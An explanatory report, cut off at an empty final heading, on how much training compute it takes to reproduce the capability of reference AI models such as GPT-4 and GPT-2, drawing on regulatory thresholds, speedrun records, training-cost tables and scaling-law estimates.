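# Estimating the compute needed to reproduce a reference AI model's capability

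## What does it cost to match an old model today, and why would a regulator ask?

The reproduction cost of an AI model is the least computation a developer would need at a given date to train an equally capable model. It falls over time as researchers find better model designs and training methods and assemble better data, so smaller computers can eventually produce a capability that once required one of the largest in the world. The usual example is GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023.

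Governments have used training compute to decide which AI models need oversight. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. In the United States, a 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends such thresholds as a first filter because compute is easy to measure, can be estimated before training starts, and roughly correlates with capability. The relation between compute and capability shifts every year, so a regulator has reason to ask how much compute it now takes to reproduce a given capability.

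### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Today these are mostly floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. A chip's speed is measured separately, in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, which can perform up to 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, it would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

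A language model is a large collection of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training it reads text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token, and the training program nudges the parameters to make the error smaller. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, has the arithmetic for what this takes:

- To make a prediction, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, so 2 FLOP.
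- To work out how each parameter should change, it does about twice as much again, so 4 FLOP.
- Training compute is therefore about 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens the model reads. A text that it reads twice counts twice.

Training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. One A100 running at 40% of its peak speed would take about eleven days.

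You can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the share of that speed they actually reach. Large training runs typically reach 30–50% of top speed, since chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch prefers to count operations where it can, because developers often don't report this share.

### GPT-4's training compute

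Nobody outside OpenAI has official inputs for either sum for GPT-4, because OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) leaves out the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset, citing competition and safety. The public has only leaked details. Patel and Wong (2023) described the model to paying subscribers of the newsletter SemiAnalysis in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, and the details soon appeared on Twitter. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) lists about 1.8 trillion parameters, about 13 trillion training tokens, and a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the model. GPT-4 reportedly had 16 such parts, or experts, with about 111 billion parameters each, and used two at a time. OpenAI has not confirmed any of this. A rumour from two weeks earlier described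 eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, which gives about the same total.

Only the parameters in use go into the rule. Two experts make 222 billion, and the leaked account adds roughly 55 billion that every token passes through, so *N* is about 280 billion:

6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

(Using all 1.8 trillion parameters would give 1.4 × 10²⁶, more than six times too much.)

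Epoch's published estimate, based on the hardware used, is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the leaked account, about 25,000 A100s ran for 90 to 100 days at 32–36% of top speed, which gives 1.9 to 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The two methods agree, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because both use numbers from the same leak, and whoever compiled it may have derived some of those numbers from the others.

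One partial check on the estimate of GPT-4's compute comes from the start-up Inflection, which reported that its model Inflection-2.5 used 40% as much compute as GPT-4 and had earlier reported 10²⁵ FLOP for that model's predecessor. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP assumes that the newer model took at least as much compute as the older one. If so, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But Inflection may have based its figure for GPT-4 on the same rumours.

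Epoch grades its GPT-4 estimate "Low-precision" in its list of large models, but on its methods page it uses GPT-4 as the example of a "Speculative" estimate, meaning one with a 90% interval of a factor of 31 either way. Taken literally, that interval runs from about 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The top of that range is hard to believe because it exceeds Epoch's estimate for Grok-3, which xAI released two years later and trained on a far larger cluster. The Decoder reports a narrower range from another Epoch project, 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, which seems a fair statement of what outsiders know. Within that range, 2 × 10²⁵ is a good central guess.

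All of these numbers cover only the final training run. A developer also spends compute on experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning, and *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the total at 1.2 to 4 times the final run. The paper also shows why it is better to count FLOP than dollars. GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million, counting only energy and the hardware's depreciation during the run, but buying that hardware cost about $800 million. Dollar figures also fall as chips get cheaper, even if training methods don't improve.

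### Why a fixed threshold drifts

Suppose a legislator sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP because training a model about as capable as GPT-4 takes just over that much compute. Then methods improve, and a developer matches GPT-4 with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The new model can do whatever worried the legislator about the old one, but the law does not cover it. The same threshold now covers efficiently trained models only if they are more capable than GPT-4.

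If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *r* each year, a threshold that started at *T* must fall to *T* / *r*ᵗ after *t* years to keep matching that capability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of *r* between 3 and 60. The compute needed to reproduce GPT-4 would fall below the EU's threshold within about eight months of its release at the low rate, and within about two months at the high one. After the three and a half years since March 2023, matching GPT-4 at the low rate would take about 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or six weeks on a thousand A100s. At the high rate it would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, little more than a day on a single A100, which is not credible. Whatever the high estimates measured, regulators should not compound them over several years to set a legal threshold. They would do better to measure the compute currently needed, and to repeat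 the measurement periodically.

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a stricter regime in mind than the EU's. States would prohibit training above a compute threshold and move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. This works only as long as training a dangerous model takes more compute than the threshold allows and a cluster too big to hide. Both conditions weaken as the compute needed to train such models falls. States can restore the first by lowering the threshold, but the second gets harder to restore each time because smaller clusters are easier to hide. In the extreme case, a single consumer graphics card would be enough to train a dangerous model.

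Heim and Koessler count increasing efficiency as a reason to lower a compute threshold, but they also list reasons to raise one. Models above the threshold may turn out to pose little risk. As computing gets cheaper, smaller developers come into scope. The duties burden them more, and overseeing a larger number of developers costs the regulator more. Society may also get better at coping with attacks and failures. Estimating the compute needed to reproduce a capability therefore helps a regulator that has already decided which capability matters to find the corresponding compute level, but it can't settle where the threshold belongs.

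The largest companies have long been able to match an old model. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could already do 23 runs of GPT-4's original size each month, even without better training methods. The compute needed to reproduce a model matters for everyone else, because a regulator can use it to estimate how small a developer can be and still match that model.

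### What the reproduction cost depends on

The compute needed to match GPT-4 is a definite quantity only once four things are fixed: the date, the reference model, the test of a match, and the inputs the developer may use. It is then the smallest amount of compute used by any training run that meets those conditions.

The available methods depend on the date and on the developer, since a leading company may know methods it has not published. The minimum over all developers is the least compute anyone could use to match the old model. A university group with the same amount of compute might fall well short of that model's capability.

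The reference model needs a version as well as a name. OpenAI sold several models under the GPT-4 label, and Epoch's list has separate entries for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, with GPT-4o at nearly twice the compute of the original GPT-4. A developer who matches the March 2023 model may not have matched the later ones.

The most debatable part of the estimate is how to test whether a new model matches the old one. In OpenAI's report, GPT-4 correctly answered 86.4% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. It solved 67.0% of the programming tasks in HumanEval and 92.0% of the grade-school math problems in GSM-8K, though OpenAI had included part of GSM-8K's training set in GPT-4's training data. It scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam and the bottom 5% on the competitive programming site Codeforces. A new model could do better than GPT-4 on code but worse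 on law. If HumanEval is the only test, a small model trained mostly on code might pass, and reproducing GPT-4's capability will appear to take very little compute. Matching GPT-4 on all of these tests takes more. Scores also depend on how each test is run. OpenAI gave GPT-4 five worked examples before each MMLU question and none before the HumanEval tasks, and it let the model write out its reasoning on GSM-8K.

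As for inputs, the important question is whether the developer may learn from another model. Two quantities need separate names:

- The independent reproduction cost is the minimum for a developer who uses no output or weights of a comparable or stronger model.
- The teacher-assisted cost is the minimum for a developer who may use them, counting only the new model's own training and none of the teacher's.

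The teacher-assisted cost can never exceed the independent cost, because a developer who is free to use a teacher is also free to ignore it. The size of the gap depends on how well abilities can be transferred from one model to another, for instance through generated text. Both numbers are useful to a regulator, for different questions. A company that can download a strong open model, or pay for access to a closed one, faces the teacher-assisted cost. A threshold that counts only the new model's final run also measures this cost. The independent cost applies to a developer whom the owners of strong models have shut out. It is also a closer measure of what the field has learned about training, as opposed to what it can copy.

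The compute needed to reproduce a model's capability is a minimum, so nobody observes it directly. If a developer matches GPT-4 with 10²⁴ FLOP, the minimum is 10²⁴ FLOP or less. Perhaps the developer could have matched it with half as much but was aiming for a better model. Every successful run therefore gives an upper bound for the inputs it used, and the bound is tight only if the developer was trying to minimize compute.

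### Catch-up progress and progress at the frontier

The rate of catch-up progress is the factor by which the compute needed to reproduce an existing model's capability falls each year. It determines, for example, how soon another model can reach that capability with a tenth of the compute the first one used. Measuring it requires release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute for existing models.

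People also use "algorithmic progress" to mean how much new methods improve the best models, given the compute those models have. This progress at the frontier is much harder to measure because it depends on a training run that nobody did, one with an earlier year's methods and today's compute. Researchers usually train a series of small models with the old methods instead, fit a curve to their results and extrapolate. They then express the gain as "effective compute", which Epoch AI explains as the actual training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If the new methods are four times as efficient, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, measured against the old methods.

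The two rates would be the same if a new method cut compute by the same factor at every scale and every developer had equal access to it, but there are good reasons to expect them to differ. Unlike a developer at the frontier, one that is catching up can train its model on a stronger model's outputs, and it already knows that the goal is reachable and often roughly how to reach it. On the other hand, if extra compute has diminishing returns at the frontier, a modest improvement in method there may help as much as an enormous amount of extra compute.

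The regulator's question is about catch-up. The threshold is meant to represent a fixed capability that some model reached in the past, and the regulator wants to know how little compute others now need to reach it. Whether a saving came from a clever idea or from copying doesn't matter, unless the regulator asks how much compute a developer would need without copying. Frontier progress is relevant to other problems, such as how fast the best systems would improve if AI took over AI research. A rate taken from that debate may be far off when used to adjust a threshold.

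Uncertainty about GPT-4's own compute doesn't affect the estimate of the compute needed to match it today, only the estimate of how fast that requirement has fallen. The present requirement is based on the compute of new models, which also has to be estimated, and GPT-4 only sets the capability they must match. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model matching GPT-4 with the least compute today needed 10²³ FLOP. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the requirement has fallen by a factor of 4.6 a year over three and a half years. The factor is 3.7 if GPT-4 took 10²⁵ FLOP and 7.2 if it took 10²⁶. An error in the new model's compute would change both the present requirement and the rate.

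Researchers can estimate the compute needed to match an old model today in three ways. The most direct is to train new models to reach the old model's score and record the lowest compute that succeeds. If a full run is too expensive, they can train a series of small models, fit a scaling law (a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or compute) and solve it for the compute at which the error would equal the old model's. The third way, benchmark matching, requires no training. Researchers search released models for those that score at least as well as the reference model, then take the one with the lowest training compute.

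## What do actual training runs aimed at an old model's score show?

The first method is to train new models until one reaches the old model's score. Each success sets an upper bound on the compute needed, which later runs can lower. Failed runs can't establish a lower bound. If a team uses 10²³ FLOP and misses the target, its own combination of model design, data and settings fell short, but another team might succeed with the same compute or half of it. If many skilled teams try different approaches and all fail, though, success with much less compute becomes unlikely.

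If a leading developer has a better training recipe than the published ones, the minimum compute needed to match the old model's score is lower than any public run can achieve. A regulator that sets its compute threshold from public runs would then set it too high to catch that developer's model.

### Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied this method to AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. Their target was 79.1% "top-5" accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, meaning that the right label was among the model's five best guesses 79.1% of the time. That is what AlexNet scored when they retrained it. (The original paper reported 83.0%.)

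They took public code for later image models, trained each with mostly default settings, and recorded how many epochs (full passes over the 1.28 million training images) it needed to match AlexNet. For the newest model, EfficientNet, they got the number from its developers. They calculated compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images per epoch and the number of epochs.

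| Model | Epochs to match AlexNet | Billion operations per image | Compute saving over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90 | 0.77 | 1× |
| VGG-11 | 12 | 7.98 | 0.7× |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 0.57 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 20 | 0.14 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 4 | 0.39 | 44× |

By 2019 the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months, or falling by a factor of 1.7 a year. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes over the data than AlexNet, and each pass took half as many operations. The balance differed for other models. Each GoogLeNet pass took 2.6 times as many operations as an AlexNet pass, but GoogLeNet needed so few passes that it used less compute in total.

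VGG-11 ended up more accurate than AlexNet, but it took 38% more compute to reach AlexNet's level. A model built to beat an older one may therefore need more compute to match it than the older one used.

The results were also quite sensitive to training details. At first, many models matched AlexNet at exactly the 31st epoch, because the default settings cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) by a factor of ten at that point. When Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate smoothly instead, measured efficiency often improved by 2 to 4 times, with little effect on the models' final accuracy. AlexNet's own training also ran longer than it needed to. It had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs, and if it had stopped there, the measured saving would have been 30-fold.

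The rate was similar for a higher target, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 model. The compute needed to reach it halved every 17 months. The rate didn't hold for other tasks. In English-to-French translation, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, matched a three-year-old system with 61 times less compute, a halving every six months. A rate measured on one kind of model is therefore a poor guide to another, and a regulator interested in language models should look at runs that reproduce language models.

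### Matching the smallest GPT-2

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 in several sizes, has the richest record of repeated runs of any language model. In May 2024, Andrej Karpathy used llm.c, his compact training program, to reproduce the smallest version, which has 124 million parameters. The run took 45 minutes on eight H100s, Nvidia's successor to the A100. The model reached a loss of 3.28 on unseen text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and a loss of 3.28 means the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives the correct tokens is about 1 in 27.

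*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) turned this into an open contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants try to reach a loss of 3.28 on eight H100s as fast as possible. They can change almost anything except the stream of training text. Because identical runs give slightly different losses, contestants must repeat their runs until a statistical test puts the average at or below 3.28 with *p* < 0.01.

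The record fell to 5 minutes in November 2024 and below 3 minutes in January 2025. It was 2 minutes 20 seconds by that autumn, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. METR (2026), which tests the abilities of AI systems, counted 77 records by March 2026, when the time stood at 86 seconds. djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, describes a run of 81.2 seconds that May. Wang (2026) credits the fastest reported time, 77.3 seconds in June 2026, to the company Recursive and its AI research system. That run was 35 times faster than Karpathy's.

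Faster code could explain some of the gain, since the contest measures time rather than operations. The rule from the previous section gives a rough check. Karpathy's run used 10 billion tokens, so it took about 6 × 124 million × 10 billion ≈ 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. By January 2025 the record run used only 0.73 billion tokens, or 5.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Compute had fallen 14-fold and time 15-fold. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) used AI models to estimate the FLOP of later records as well, and found that faster code and better use of the chips account for only a factor of 1.1 over the whole contest. Karpathy's program was already fast, so contestants had to reduce the number of operations.

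### How loose was the first bound?

A 35-fold fall in two years is almost 6-fold a year, far above the rate for AlexNet. But Karpathy had kept the 2019 design, so contestants could draw on five years of published research at once. METR classified every record by the origin of its main idea. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas by 3.0, and inventions made for the contest by 1.6. *modded nanogpt remixed* reports that a well-tuned standard transformer takes only 10 minutes 15 seconds.

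A large part of the early drop therefore came from tightening a loose upper bound. In May 2024, matching GPT-2 already required much less compute than Karpathy's first run used, but nobody had tried hard to find out how much less. Gundlach spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2's release and gets a factor of 1.6 a year, which seems the better reading. A regulator that commissioned two official runs a year apart could easily mistake its own team's growing skill for progress in the field.

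The contest also shows that an idea can work after its first version fails, so one failure is weak evidence against it. djdumpling and two classmates tried a couple of dozen ideas, most of which made training worse. One idea was to remove the part of certain layers' output that repeats information the model already has about the current token. When the strength of the removal was fixed, every run narrowly missed the target, with an average loss of 3.2816. They then let the model learn the strength for each part of the network and applied the correction to more layers. This lowered the average loss to 3.2787 in 1,410 training steps, 30 fewer than the previous record.

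### Matching the largest GPT-2

In 2025 Karpathy released nanochat, a program for training small chatbots, which has its own contest. The target is the score of the largest GPT-2, with about 1.5 billion parameters, which got 0.2565 on CORE, a combination of 22 tests. At the launch, Willison reported in *nanochat* that training for 12 hours on eight H100s gave a model slightly better than GPT-2. nanochat's *Leaderboard* lists times of 3.04 hours on 29 January 2026 and 1.80 hours on 9 March. An AI agent found the last set of improvements by experimenting on a 12-layer model, and they carried over to the 24-layer one.

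The 3.04-hour run used 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, according to its log. The 1.80-hour run also had 24 layers but was trained on 8.7 tokens per parameter, down from 12. If compute per token stayed the same, it used about 3.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. By that estimate, compute fell by a factor of 1.4 and time by a factor of 1.7. Most of the difference between the two factors probably comes from 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but faster.

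OpenAI didn't publish the training compute of GPT-2, its 2019 model. Karpathy believes the model read about 100 billion tokens, counting repeats, which would put the total at 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. On that estimate, the compute needed to match its score has fallen 29-fold in seven years, again a factor of 1.6 a year. Gundlach thinks the number of passes over the data could be off by a factor of 3 either way, so anything from 1.4 to 1.9 a year is plausible.

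The largest single reduction in training time came from changing the dataset. Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success before a user suggested Nvidia's ClimbMix, which helped cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. The NanoGPT speedrun forbids such changes, so its records overstate the compute a developer would need if they could choose their data. However, developers often use stronger models to select or rewrite training text, so a low compute figure from a contest that allows any dataset may not show how much compute it would take to reproduce the capability without those models.

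The dollar cost of training a model to GPT-2's level has fallen much faster than the compute needed. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that OpenAI paid about $43,000 to train GPT-2 (32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for a week, at $8 an hour each). At $24 an hour for eight H100s, the 1.80-hour run costs about $43, a thousand times less. Gundlach breaks down the savings in a similar comparison, between GPT-2 in 2019 and Karpathy's $672 reproduction of its largest version in 2024. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 10 and fewer operations for about 3. The remaining factor of 2 or so presumably comes from using more of the chips' top speed, though Gundlach warns that the inputs are so rough that there may be no such factor. Karpathy's figure that training GPT-2 gets 2.5 times cheaper each year is about dollars, so a regulator that lowered a FLOP threshold at that rate would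 lower it too fast.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

GPT-4 took several hundred thousand times as much compute as these runs, and methods that save compute on a small model may not help a large one. Jordan tested this over a modest range in October 2024 by applying the speedrun recipe to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. By then, the recipe had made the 124-million-parameter model about 3.5 times faster to train. The larger model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, and cost $233 to train. Karpathy's version cost $576, about 2.5 times as much, so the larger model kept most of the saving. Jordan concedes that some of the tricks probably won't scale.

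Other methods from the speedrun clearly do carry over to large models. Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters, came out of the speedrun and was later used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models. Some methods may also save more compute at large scale than at small, and a contest on small models would miss them. The factor of 1.6 a year could therefore be too high or too low for GPT-4. The compute needed now can only be estimated by extrapolating from small runs until someone trains a model at GPT-4's level and measures it directly.

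### Rules for an official run

MLPerf Training, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long computer systems take to train a model to a set quality. Its "closed" division holds the model and training procedure nearly constant to compare hardware and software, while its "open" division lets entrants change the model and procedure too. A regulator would want something like the open division, but scored in FLOP, because time and money also reflect other kinds of progress. In DawnBench, an earlier contest, entrants cut the cost of reaching ResNet-50's accuracy 184-fold, to $12.60, but Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed for the same target fell only tenfold.

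The rules would also have to account for luck. Karpathy ran the 2.02-hour recipe seven times without changing anything, and the scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677. Four of the seven runs beat GPT-2, and the average score barely did. Nobody will repeat a run at GPT-4's level seven times, so an official run should be planned to score somewhat above the target, with a margin based on how much scores vary between smaller runs.

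Luck matters even more when a team tries many recipes and keeps the best. METR (2026) had AI agents try to improve the speedrun record, then reran their final programs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had seemed to make progress, but on the rerun their programs were no faster than the starting point. Some of the gains from the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 held up. A regulator should confirm the winning recipe in a fresh run before it publishes its compute estimate.

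Each compute budget needs its own training run, because testing one large run at intervals to see when it first reaches the target overstates the compute needed. Training runs usually lower the learning rate towards the end, and much of the improvement comes then. djdumpling found that the last 200 or so steps almost entirely decide whether a speedrun entry passes. A model halfway through a long run hasn't had that final stage, so it will score worse than one from a run planned to be half as long.

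### What a run at GPT-4's level would cost

Suppose a regulator wants to check whether 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to match GPT-4. That would be a twentieth of the original's estimated compute, or a fall of about 2.4 times a year since March 2023. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, and 40% of that is a reasonable expectation in a large cluster:

10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 694,000 chip-hours

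A thousand chips would take 29 days. The assumed speed is a bit conservative. Nanochat's 3.04-hour run works out at 4.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, though it used a single machine rather than a large cluster.

Karpathy's *nanochat* page put the rental price at about $3 per H100-hour in spring 2026. It also mentioned interruptible ("spot") capacity, which works out to just under $1. A customer who rents a thousand chips for a month might get a discount, so $2 to $3 seems a fair range.

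| Compute of the final run | H100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 69,000 | $140,000 | $210,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 694,000 | $1.4 million | $2.1 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.9 million | $14 million | $21 million |

Experiments and failed attempts add to the cost of the final run. If total compute is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, as Cottier and colleagues estimate for frontier models, the compute cost of a 10²⁴ FLOP run rises to between $1.7 million and $8.3 million. Ten engineers working for a year at $150 an hour, the rate METR uses, would add $3 million, bringing the whole project to roughly $5 million to $11 million.

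That pays for a competent attempt, but getting close to the true minimum takes far more work. From interviews with two frequent contributors to the speedrun, METR estimates that each 1% gain in speed takes about 16 hours of labour, or $2,400. Halving the time would take about 70 such gains and $170,000, even though the model trains in under two minutes. Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power, ran AI agents on a version of the contest scored by training steps instead of time. The agents used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours to cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

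A regulator could also start with enough compute to be fairly sure of success, say 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and halve the budget until a run misses the target. Because each run costs half as much as the last, all the runs together cost less than twice the first, or under $17 million at $3 an hour. The last successful run gives an upper bound on the compute needed, but the failed run doesn't establish a lower bound, because a better training recipe might reach the target with the same compute.

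## Can scaling laws give the cost without a full training run?

A training run at GPT-4's level may cost over a million dollars. Extrapolating from small models is far cheaper, but the resulting forecast can be too high or too low, so it is not a firm upper bound.

### The loss formula

Most forecasts start from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. People call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model DeepMind trained with its help:

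*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*ᵅ + *B* / *D*ᵝ

- *L* is the loss on unseen text, as in the speedrun.
- *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens.
- *E* is the irreducible loss. It would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.
- *A* and *B* set the size of two penalties, one for having a finite model and one for having finite data.
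- α and β set how quickly those penalties shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use DeepMind's fitted values: *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With GPT-4's leaked figures of about 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, the formula gives

*L* = 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.087 ≈ 1.83

This is only an illustration. DeepMind fitted the constants to its own training text and to models without GPT-4's mixture-of-experts design, so GPT-4's real loss could be quite different.

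A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it, and one of these combinations gives the lowest loss. Gundlach and colleagues solve for that combination and turn the result around, which gives the least compute *C* for a target loss:

*C* = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (*L* − 1.69)⁶·⁵

| Target loss | Compute needed | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1.82 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 62% more |
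| 1.83 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | |
| 1.84 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 36% less |

More compute can only reduce the 0.14 of loss above the irreducible loss. An error of 0.01 is half a percent of the total loss but 7% of this reducible part, and the power of 6.5 magnifies its effect on the implied compute. For a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP, the same 0.01 error would change the implied compute by only about 7%.

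The irreducible loss is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues mention a reanalysis of DeepMind's data that put it at 1.8 instead of 1.69. That difference of 0.11 is almost as large as the whole 0.14. A refit changes the other constants too, so the two fits can give similar predictions for the models in the data but very different predictions for much larger ones.

A training method that is four times as efficient gives a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP an effective compute of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which lowers the loss from 1.83 to about 1.80. Because a fourfold efficiency gain changes the loss by less than 0.03 at this scale, a forecast with an error of 0.01 can easily miss a good part of the gain.

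### A rate from old models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used the formula in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* to estimate how fast methods had improved. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known size, amount of training data, publication date and loss on one of three standard texts. Two of the texts came from Wikipedia and one from an older collection of news articles.

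They then added time to the formula by assuming that better methods make each parameter and each token count for more every year. *N* becomes *N* × eᵃᵗ and *D* becomes *D* × eᵇᵗ, where *t* is the number of years since a reference date and *a* and *b* are rates to estimate from the data. Since compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, effective compute grows at the rate *a* + *b*. For example, if the value of a parameter doubled every 24 months and the value of a token every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

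"Algorithmic progress in language models" tests about 90 variants of a scaling-law formula. In the preferred variant, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5–14.3), so it falls by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8–6.3). Pooling the ten variants that best predicted held-out models widens the interval for the halving time to 1.5–17.6 months.

Epoch AI, where several of the researchers worked, has since recalculated the interval with updated data. It now estimates a factor of 3 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 64, so the halving time could be anywhere from two to twenty months. Parker Whitfill found a bug in the code, though fixing it hardly changed the results. His more serious objection is that the formula treats all developers at a given date as having equally good methods, when some clearly have better ones. If the developers with the most compute also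 have the best methods, the formula can't separate the two effects, and Epoch AI accepts that progress may have been as much as nine times slower than the original estimate.

Extrapolating from the ten pooled variants, Ho and colleagues get a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. They warn against taking this literally, because no two models in their data show a gain of even 10,000-fold. They also say they have no compelling evidence that modern methods would let a tiny model match a very large one. One reason, according to Epoch AI's summary of the work, is that the value of an innovation depends on the size of the model. The estimate is best treated as a record of past progress. It covers only the main training run on text, and its data end in the year GPT-4 came out, so it can't show how far the compute needed to match GPT-4 has fallen since.

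### Why the gain depends on scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for innovations that could add up to a 22,000-fold saving in compute. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. No single component changed the compute needed by more than 4-fold, and most changed it far less. A newer activation function (a simple operation between a layer's multiplications) reduced it by a factor of 1.17, and the choice between three learning-rate schedules changed it by less than 5%.

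The savings from individual changes didn't multiply. Based on separate tests, four of the changes together should have reduced compute by a factor of 3.4. When Gundlach and colleagues put all four old components into one model, the fitted curves showed only a 1.33-fold difference. Comparing individual training runs instead gave 2.7-fold, so the result is sensitive to how it is measured. Components seem to depend on each other, so a single old component reduces efficiency more in a modern model than it did in the model it came from.

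The large gains came from changes that help more as compute grows. The most important was the move from the LSTM, the leading kind of language model before 2017, to the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of small sizes. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. Epoch AI estimates that the transformer took about 10¹⁵ FLOP of training to reach the first loss and about 3 × 10¹⁶ to reach the second.

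The gap widens because the transformer's loss falls faster with compute. In the fitted curves, the loss above an irreducible 1.9 is proportional to *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁹³ for the transformer and *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁶⁷ for the LSTM. The compute an LSTM needs to match the transformer therefore grows faster than the transformer's own compute, and the transformer's advantage rises about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in its compute. At that rate, an advantage of 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP grows to about 12,000-fold at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the level Gundlach and colleagues use for leading models in 2025. A further factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which they take from other papers, brings this close to their published total of 21,400-fold.

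The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most extra compute into larger models, which DeepMind corrected with its formula in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a developer following the old advice at 2 × 10²³ FLOP would need nearly ten times as much compute as necessary, though Ho and colleagues estimate that the correction reduced the compute needed for the largest models at the time of their study by a factor of only 2 to 4. The old advice was itself a scaling law, and it was wrong partly because Kaplan's team had fitted it to small models, so a regulator that extends a curve from small models runs the same risk.

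When efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the model used for comparison. If a developer trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year without changing the method, its models appear to become 63% more efficient each year compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Compared with an ordinary transformer, they are always twice as efficient, so the rate of progress is zero. Both measurements are correct, but only the second shows that the developer's method has not improved.

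A regulator has to make the comparison with GPT-4, at the scale needed to match it. The two large changes, the transformer in 2017 and DeepMind's correction in 2022, both came before GPT-4's release, so they can't have reduced the compute needed to match it since then. A rate that includes them would overstate how fast that compute is falling.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

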